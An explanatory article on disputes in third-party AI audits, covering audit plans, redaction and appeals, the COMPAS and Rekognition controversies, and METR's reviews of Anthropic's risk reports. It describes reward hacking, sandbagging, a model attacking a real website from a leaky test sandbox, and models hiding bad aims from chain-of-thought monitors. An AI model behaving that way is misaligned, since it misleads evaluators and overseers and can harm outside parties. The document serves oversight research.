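# When AI auditors and developers disagree: audit plans, false positives and appeals

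## What a third-party AI audit is and where disagreement enters

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an outside body that checks it against stated claims or standards. The company is called the developer, and the outside body is called the auditor, or the evaluator if it mainly tests models. Other industries have long had similar checks, such as accounting firms examining the books of listed companies and Underwriters Laboratories testing consumer products. AI auditing is newer and focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Private contracts still set most of its rules.

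*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the paper, mature auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Journalists and lawmakers use the word more loosely, for almost any outside examination.

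Developers also test their own models, and their staff know the systems better than outside auditors can. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside work complements internal testing and does not replace it. But a company that tests its own model also wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

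An audit is also broader than an evaluation, which is a single test or measurement, such as a set of exam questions put to a model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as the formal process built on such tests. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes an evaluation from an assessment, a broader judgement that can also rest on documents and interviews. The distinction matters in a dispute because a developer can accept that its model scored 38 out of 60 and still reject the conclusion the auditor draws from the score.

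A handful of organisations carry out most third-party AI audits. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) describes them as small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies the inner workings of models (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models.

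Developers and charities fund third-party AI audits. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, Tech Policy Press called philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small, and proposed that developers pay into a common fund.

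Most audits are voluntary. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, and independent evaluation is one of its four measures. The one-page accord does not say how to carry it out, as Reuters noted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California has passed laws on standards for verification bodies and a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Elsewhere, a developer can generally decline an audit, and the contract is the closest thing to a set of rules.

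### One audit from plan to follow-up

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model. An auditor tests whether the model could coach a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus, and reports that it could. The developer replies that the test was faulty.

Before work starts, the two sides agree on an audit plan that covers scope, access, methods, thresholds, timing and publication. Here the auditor has sixty unpublished questions, and the plan says the auditor will report a dangerous ability if the model answers at least thirty correctly. At this stage, the two sides are likely to disagree about which version of the model to test. The developer wants the auditor to test the version customers will use, with the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The auditor wants to test it without them, since a determined user may find a way past them.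 Testing without safeguards supports a claim about what the model is able to do, while testing with them supports a claim about how well they work. If the plan doesn't specify the version, the developer can object afterwards that the auditor tested the wrong thing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can change them once the results are in. They also want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up, which is in tension with the first aim. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a company, suggests partly reconciling the two by fixing access rights beforehand and including a procedure for requesting more.

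The developer controls access, so the next dispute is over what it provides. It may supply the unguarded model but refuse the auditor's request for records of the model's training. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant requests by default and explain any refusal, though they concede that the parties may disagree about whether a request is necessary. Brundage and colleagues go further and would let the auditor count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Access to people raises the same problem. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that, under the agreements of November 2026, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to.

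The auditor runs the test, and a grading program gives credit for 38 answers. Such a score can be too high or too low, and OpenAI's playbook lists the usual causes. It is too high if the model exploits a loophole in the grading (reward hacking), or if the answers were in its training data or within reach of its web browser (contamination). It is too low if the model refuses to answer or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), or if the auditor gives it poor tools or too little computing budget. Broken questions can also make the score wrong.

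These faults can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers rejected successes that came from reward hacking. In a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, increasing the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%.

An audit can report a problem that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). The developer has a commercial reason to look for audit errors that make its system look more dangerous than it is, and much less reason to look for errors that make it look safer. An auditor who checks only what the developer complains about will therefore tend to understate the danger.

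In the invented case, the auditor's draft finding is that the model scored 38 out of 60, above the threshold, and so could help an untrained person grow the virus. The developer objects that twelve of the credited answers are too vague to act on, that the grading program gave credit for the right keywords, and that answering written questions is very different from coaching someone at a lab bench. It also reruns the test and gets 34. The rerun proves little, because models do not give identical answers each time, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as an unavoidable limit on replicating a result. The plan should have fixed the number of runs.

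In factual review, the developer can point out errors in the draft, and the auditor decides what to change. The auditor rereads the twelve answers, agrees with the developer about five and withdraws the credit for them. The score falls to 33 and the finding stands. Had the auditor agreed about all twelve, the score would be 26 and there would be no finding, so the result depends on the other seven answers and on who judges them. Charnock and colleagues recommend a time limit for this stage. Brundage and colleagues would include the objections and the auditor's replies in the final record.

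The next step is redaction, the removal of confidential or dangerous details before publication. Both sides will want to cut the laboratory steps. The developer may also want to cut a passage on how its safeguards work, while the auditor may think readers need it. Charnock and colleagues relay limits proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The auditor then adds a redaction statement, a public note on whether the cuts removed anything important to its conclusions.

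The simplest dispute at publication is over timing, since a warning is less useful a month after the model's release than before it. Omissions from the published text matter too. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outsiders, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The average was 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Readers of such reports have little information for judging a disputed finding.

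The last stage is follow-up. The developer retrains the model to refuse questions about the virus and says the problem is fixed, but the auditor wants to test again. They may disagree about whether the fix works, or whether the old finding applies to the new version. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit conclusions should lapse when the conditions they were based on change. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish the recommendations it accepts and its reasons for declining the rest, and want serious unresolved concerns to go to the company's board.

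### Correction, redaction, veto and appeal

Arguments about audits often run together four procedures that answer different complaints.

| Procedure | The developer's position | Who decides | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The statement is wrong | The auditor | The score drops from 38 to 33 |
| Redaction | The statement may be true, but it reveals a secret or a hazard | The developer, on agreed grounds, with a public note from the auditor | The laboratory steps disappear and the score stays |
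| Veto | The developer does not want the report out | The developer alone | Nobody outside learns the score |
| Appeal | The auditor has misjudged the evidence | Someone other than the original auditor | A second virologist marks the seven disputed answers |

A single contract clause can combine several of them. Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 from its agreements with testers require the testers to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI said the review checks for confidentiality, which is a ground for redaction, and for factual accuracy, which is a ground for correction. But a right to approve can also work as a veto. The excerpts define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and any work product the tester creates with them. Under such terms, the 38 in the invented case would be confidential until the model's release. In October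 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

Charnock and colleagues discuss a more open form of veto, an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings while the public still learns the audit's purpose and dates. They recommend against blocking rights but grant that an exit clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part.

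Appeal is the procedure AI contracts are least likely to spell out. Taking an ignored finding to the company's board is not an appeal, because the auditor is asking the board to act on the finding and nobody reconsiders whether it is right. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disagreements that review cannot settle.

### What each side has to protect

The developer guards its code, its training methods, its users' data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. Anthropic says it keeps such material from the public because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, developers also worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals, and the two sides have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work. One of Reuters' sources said that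 what a company regards as a trade secret can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

An auditor's main secret is its unpublished test questions. Once they reach a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Some test material is also dangerous because, for example, a marking guide for a virology test is partly a set of correct instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute, summarising a paper by its Canadian counterpart, gives both misuse and contamination as reasons to withhold such datasets.

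A dispute puts all of this at risk. To show that the seven answers are vague, the developer has to read the questions and the marking guide, and the auditor can then hardly trust the same test on the developer's next model. If the developer claims instead that the questions leaked into the training data, someone has to search that data for them, although the developer closely guards the data and the auditor guards the questions just as closely. Finding the questions there would not settle the dispute, because a model that has memorised the answer to a dangerous question can still give that answer to a user. Contamination shows only that the score overstates how the model would do on questions it has never seen.

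### Two ways to fail

One danger is that the developer gets a true finding weakened through repeated objections. In the invented case, it could dispute the seven answers, then the marking guide, then the word "coach", each time with a reasonable-sounding point, until the release date has passed. The auditor is small and needs the developer's permission to do its next audit. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum demands that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no reward that depends on what they find. These conditions rule out a veto and a bribe but do less about an auditor's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same criticism of the Forum's fuller standard, AEF-1, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that it cannot stop the prospect of future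 access from influencing present evaluations.

The opposite danger is an auditor whose mistakes nobody can correct. An auditor with editorial control judges complaints about its own errors, and a false alarm could delay a release or hurt a company's share price. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, describes a 2026 test by the security firm Irregular in which a supposedly sealed environment could reach the public internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. Irregular fixed the fault and notified those affected. The commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovered such an error months later could tell a client which of the client's runs used the faulty set-up.

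Giving the auditor the final decision reduces the first danger but increases the second, and giving it to the developer does the reverse. An appeal to an outsider avoids that choice, but the outsider has to understand the test, have no stake in the result, and be trusted by both sides with their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that few people have the relevant expertise, and many of those who do have worked for the developers.

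## COMPAS and Amazon Rekognition: findings disputed with no agreed plan

Outsiders can also audit an AI system without a contract. In the 2010s, journalists and academics tested commercial products using public records or ordinary customer accounts. Two of these audits led to long public disputes, one over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and the other over Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service. Neither auditor had agreed with the company on what the test would measure, and nobody had the authority to rule on the company's objections.

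### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

On May 23, 2016, the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants and that courts in several states used its scores in setting bail and in sentencing. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, produced the scores from a questionnaire and criminal records. Race was not one of the questions, and the company kept the calculation secret.

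ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores under Florida's open-records law, so they did not need the formula. They started with the records of 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method and reports a check of 400 matches, of which 3.75% were wrong. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

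The reporters based two choices that shaped the result on Northpointe's guide for practitioners. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, because the guide describes the score as a prediction over that period. They also grouped medium scores (5 to 7 out of 10) with high scores (8 to 10) as "higher risk", because, according to the guide, supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores.

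| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend (positive predictive value, or PPV) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The false positives in the table are COMPAS's mistakes about people. Whether ProPublica's finding was itself a false positive is a separate question.

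Northpointe had objected by letter before publication, and the day before the article appeared it gave the reporters the basics of its formula without the calculations. It followed up with a 37-page critique that relied on the last row of the table. A judge wants to know how often a given score proves right, and for COMPAS that was about 60% of the time for both groups. Northpointe called the unequal error rates a natural consequence of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

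ProPublica replied in July that this was true but incomplete, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score anyway. Its reply quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

Some of Northpointe's other objections could be checked against the data. The company complained that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. When ProPublica counted only high scores as higher risk, the rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, so the relative gap grew. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica also conceded an error in the time records of four people out of 10,985, which did not change the results.

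Both of ProPublica's replies contained mistakes. One said that 45% of black defendants with higher-risk scores had been misclassified, but 45% is the share of black non-reoffenders who got such scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. The technical reply said that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own figures are 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. The claim was based on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a high score raises the odds of reoffending, not the resulting odds. An independent reviewer might have caught these mistakes, but ProPublica was answering objections to its own work and Northpointe was defending a product.

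### Why the two measures had to disagree

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the clash with a short identity. Take a group in which a share p reoffends; this is the group's base rate. The tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders (the false negative rate) and flags the rest as high risk, so the correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If a share PPV of all flags prove right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. The false positive rate (FPR) is their share of the people who do not reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p:

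FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool treats two groups of 1,000 people identically by Northpointe's measure, with a PPV of 0.6 in each, and also misses 35% of the reoffenders in each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly flags 325 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it flags about 542 people, 217 of them wrongly, which is 43% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 260 of them and wrongly flags about 173 others, which is 29% of the 600 non-reoffenders. The 14-point gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

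By ProPublica's count, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward data reoffended. With those base rates, no tool with equal PPVs can also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would make COMPAS miss around 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%. The alternative is to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group, which she thought might be preferable in some cases.

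*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result about three fairness conditions for scores that are probabilities. First, a score should be equally accurate in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Second, the average score of non-reoffenders should be the same in both groups. Third, the average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. The paper does not recommend which condition to give up.

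Northpointe was therefore right that unequal error rates follow from its definition of fairness. But the identity shows only that some imbalance must exist, not how large it is or that it is harmless. Chouldechova calculated that if people with high scores get harsher penalties, black defendants who will not reoffend will on average get harsher penalties than white defendants who will not reoffend. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap in scores. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

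Both COMPAS's makers and ProPublica used arrests as the outcome, which she also questioned because police never identify many offenders. According to FBI figures she cited, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, arrest data distort the base rates and any fairness measure based on them.

Later researchers could recheck the audit because ProPublica had published its data and code. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake that was not among the objections ProPublica answered in 2016. ProPublica had left out non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for a full two years, but had kept reoffenders scored in the same months. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45% to 36% and changes the predictive values, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates.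 The headline finding therefore survived, but both sides had interpreted it using base rates that were too high.

### Raji and Buolamwini's audit of Rekognition

The second dispute grew out of Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii (Face++) classified people in photographs as male or female. Common test sets consisted largely of lighter-skinned men, so they built their own. According to the MIT Media Lab, it contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which were chosen for the balance of men and women in their parliaments. The researchers grouped the faces by sex and by lighter or darker skin. Seven weeks before publication, they sent the three companies the paper with the companies' names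 removed, but gave them no say over the method.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Kairos and Amazon. They chose Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to the police. They used each service as any software developer would, took the label with the higher confidence score as its answer, and left out faces it failed to detect. Rekognition misclassified 8.66% of all faces, including 31.37% of those of darker-skinned women and none of those of lighter-skinned men. The three companies from the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

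Amazon's objections came from Matthew Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, and Michael Punke, its head of public policy. Wood called the results misleading because the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, not facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Amazon also said that police customers should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence, and complained that the researchers had not made their method available.

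This last complaint was wrong. Buolamwini told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the method had been public since her 2017 master's thesis and that the data were open for non-commercial use (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). Researchers at IBM and Microsoft who could not accept the terms of use had built comparable test sets from the published instructions. More than 70 researchers signed a letter defending the study and calling on Amazon to stop selling its face recognition to the police.

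The objection about the function tested is stronger. Guessing someone's sex and matching a suspect's photograph to a database are different tasks, so a 31% error rate on the first does not give an error rate for the second. The think tank ITIF criticised journalists on this point in its *Note to Press* (2019), citing a New York Times article that moved from sales to the police straight to the results on sex. Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, which is a reason to test matching too. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested matching in 189 algorithms from across the industry. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The results supported the researchers' suspicion about face recognition in general, but they do not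 give a figure for Rekognition's matching.

Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that the sheriff's office in Washington County, an Amazon customer, told the website Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. An audit could reasonably test the product either as Amazon advised using it or as the sheriff's office said it used it, but the two tests would support different conclusions.

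The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change a measured error rate. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% for IBM's service in August 2018. IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, which excludes many of the faces a system is most likely to get wrong. It also used different photographs, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. ITIF cited IBM's lower figure to dispute the researchers' findings, and wrongly attributed the 16.97% to the original Gender Shades study instead of the follow-up.

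Nobody adjudicated the dispute, and Amazon had not accepted the finding when it suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial equity. The suspension was for at least a year, and Amazon extended it in 2021. IBM and Microsoft also announced in June 2020 that they would stop selling facial recognition products to the police, so the timing suggests that the protests influenced Amazon at least as much as the audit did.

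### What a plan would have had to settle

Most of the argument in both cases was about choices that an audit plan can settle before anyone sees a result. The first is the metric. In the COMPAS dispute, the conclusion about the tool depended on which metric was used, and Hamilton (2019), a scholar of law and criminology, analysed each side's choice of error measure as a strategy in the argument. When base rates differ between groups and the plan requires only that a tool be "fair", each side can pick the measure that suits it once the results are in. The plan has to specify the measure, whether it addresses the judge's question or the defendant's, and how large a gap counts as a finding, as in a statistical hypothesis test.

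A plan should also specify the threshold and the configuration, which for Rekognition included the function under test. Northpointe's objection to the cut-off mattered less than Amazon's objection to the confidence threshold, because ProPublica could show that the gap persisted at the stricter cut-off. Auditors can prepare for such objections by committing in advance to report results at several thresholds, including the one the developer recommends and the one its customers use.

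The choice of groups to compare matters as much. Rekognition's overall error rate was 8.66%, but it misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* could show this only because its test set included enough of these women and the researchers counted them separately. With COMPAS, ProPublica compared black and white defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. With enough comparisons, some gap is likely to appear by chance. A developer could therefore fairly be suspicious of an auditor who chose the groups after seeing the data.

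The Rekognition audit was better protected than the COMPAS one against the charge that its method was chosen to produce a particular result. Buolamwini and Gebru had published their test set's design, their groups and their way of counting errors before anyone applied them to Amazon, so Raji and Buolamwini could not have adjusted the method to make Amazon look bad. The published method could not settle whether a test of how well software guesses a person's sex was relevant to police work.

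### Whether consent would have weakened the audits

If Northpointe and Amazon had needed to approve the plans, both audits might have found much less. Northpointe would presumably have asked for predictive value as the metric, since it had dismissed the error rates that troubled ProPublica as "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". COMPAS treated the two groups about equally on that metric, so the audit would have reported no problem. Amazon would have asked for a test of matching at 99% confidence, and the study would have included no error rates for guessing sex. Either company could also have refused to take part if it disliked the plan.

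Outside pressure also led companies to improve their systems, which might not have happened if the audit had required their consent. The three companies tested in Gender Shades had not agreed to it, but all of them released more accurate versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini attributed this partly to rivalry between the companies, which the study had named side by side. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much companies outside the study improved over the same period. The named companies may also have improved mainly on photographs like those in the test.

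Working without the company also has drawbacks. Auditors who probe a product beyond its advertised use risk breaking its terms of service or US computer-crime law. They can also misdescribe a system whose workings they cannot see. After an academic study in 2018 described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, its maker, by then renamed equivant, replied in *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these measured a defendant's needs and played no part in the risk prediction. Publishing the list would have prevented the mistake, as would a private briefing under an audit contract, which need not have revealed the formula. The Rekognition researchers were also affected personally. Raji was an undergraduate when Amazon's executives attacked their study. Buolamwini told Congress that Amazon's sponsorship of a government programme on fairness in AI had made her less inclined to apply for the programme's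 grants.

The argument against seeking the developer's consent is strong if consent means a veto over the metric, but weaker if the developer only gets a chance to comment. Northpointe could have raised the issue of base rates before ProPublica ran its analysis, and ProPublica could have planned from the start to report predictive values as prominently as error rates. Amazon could have asked for a second test of matching. The auditors could have recorded the objections, explained their decisions and gone ahead. Auditors also don't need permission to publish their plans in advance, as Buolamwini and Gebru in effect did.

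Both audits depended on access that the companies could not easily refuse. ProPublica got the COMPAS scores from a sheriff, and Raji and Buolamwini used Rekognition, which Amazon sold to the public. An auditor who wants to test an AI model before its release has neither option and has to negotiate access with the developer.

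## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: disagreements settled in writing

Anthropic writes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR reviews them. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. Since 2025 Anthropic has several times given METR access to internal records in return for some control over what METR publishes. Scripps News reported that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them.

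In the COMPAS and Rekognition disputes, outsiders reported a problem and the company objected. In METR's reviews, Anthropic argues that there is no serious problem, and METR objects to parts of the argument. A false positive is therefore an objection to sound reasoning, and a false negative is a weak step that METR does not challenge. Neither side can rewrite the other's conclusions, so a disagreement stays in the published documents unless Anthropic changes the passage or METR withdraws the objection.

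### How METR grades a disagreement

METR sorts its disagreements by topic. Some concern analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim. Others concern adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and whether a little more work would have supplied something useful. Each disagreement also gets a grade:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
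- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades 16 of Anthropic's claims. It marks the rigour and information for each claim as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical", and states separately whether METR agrees with the claim. METR agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with two. A "non-critical" mark means that METR found at least one significant issue, and METR renamed the mark in 2026 to reflect this.

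The grades measure how much a flaw affects the conclusion, not how bad the flaw is. In 2025, for example, Anthropic cited the ease of tricking Claude Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, but graded the issue as minor. A large hole in an argument can also avoid the "critical" grade if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons, as happened in 2026.

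### The October 2025 review

Anthropic published its first report of this kind on October 28, 2025, and METR's review came out the same day. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's safety policy. They considered whether Claude Opus 4 and similar models might commit sabotage, for instance by planting flaws in safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. They concluded that the risk of such sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

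METR had started work on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that showed the planned redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers, though a single interview is a weak check.

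Anthropic first told METR that it had put only a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because monitoring depends partly on reading that reasoning, and a model penalised for bad reasoning during training may learn to keep it out of the text without giving up the behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR used the corrected answer in one of its three remaining significant issues, that a model might hide bad aims without ever writing them down.

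According to a footnote in METR's review, an earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contains 9 minor and 3 significant. The total fell from 23 to 12, but more than 11 issues were removed, because some of the final 12 were new. METR said that the published report addressed many of the earlier issues, so part of the fall came from Anthropic changing its text. The count excludes points that METR raised and Anthropic addressed in conversation or separate messages.

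Readers cannot tell why each objection disappeared, because METR did not publish the earlier version. If every lost objection was METR's own mistake, at least 11 of the original 23 were false positives. If Anthropic fixed a real fault each time, METR's first version was accurate and the review improved the report. METR's remark about the changed text rules out the first case, but METR did not say how many objections fell into each group. METR may also have given way on some points where it was right. It said that Anthropic's check before publication did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone, but that assurance covers only the last stage, after the two sides had been revising their documents for two months.

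### Four questions about redactions

Anthropic showed METR its report both with and without redactions, and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts without revealing what they contained. METR answered four questions:

| Question | METR's answer in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Relatively little. The cuts covered how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. The public version marks each one. |
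| Justification: are the stated reasons sound? | Yes. The cuts fit Anthropic's two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. |
| Balance: do the cuts weigh the company's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes. Publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even harmed them. |
| Materiality: do any of the cuts matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | Two did matter to its assessment of the claims: an estimate of the growth in computing behind Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. |

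Materiality is the most useful of these for a reader, because a small, well-justified redaction can still remove the fact on which the argument depends. METR accepted both of the material cuts but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had withheld, so the final public report described the kind of information METR had received. METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify the computing estimate, so its approval of that redaction did not confirm the number.

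A nondisclosure agreement between the two organisations gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next two reviews each came as a pair of documents, which answered part of the question the 2025 footnote had left open. The first pair concerned a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the February 11 version, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy that included five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic then answered more than two dozen questions, and METR wrote a second review of the revised March 3 version. For both versions, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

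The second pair dealt with a different danger, that a model able to do researchers' work might advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself, faster than anyone could prepare for them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company could no longer cite poor scores as evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead.

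METR's review began on March 6, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement to the report. On March 25 METR sent an itemised list of disagreements, which let Anthropic answer particular objections almost three weeks before METR sent a draft review on April 14. METR sent two versions of the finished review on April 27 and published both on May 8. The review took nine weeks and covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the end, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

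The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven respondents chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five answered differently. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

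In correspondence, however, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the report had counted a missing answer as a no. It said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic may well have been right about what the respondent meant, but someone who answered a different question has given no opinion on this one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out the exchange in an appendix. The public documents disclosed the five differing answers but not the missing one, so outsiders could not have found the error from them, and METR found it because Anthropic answered its questions.

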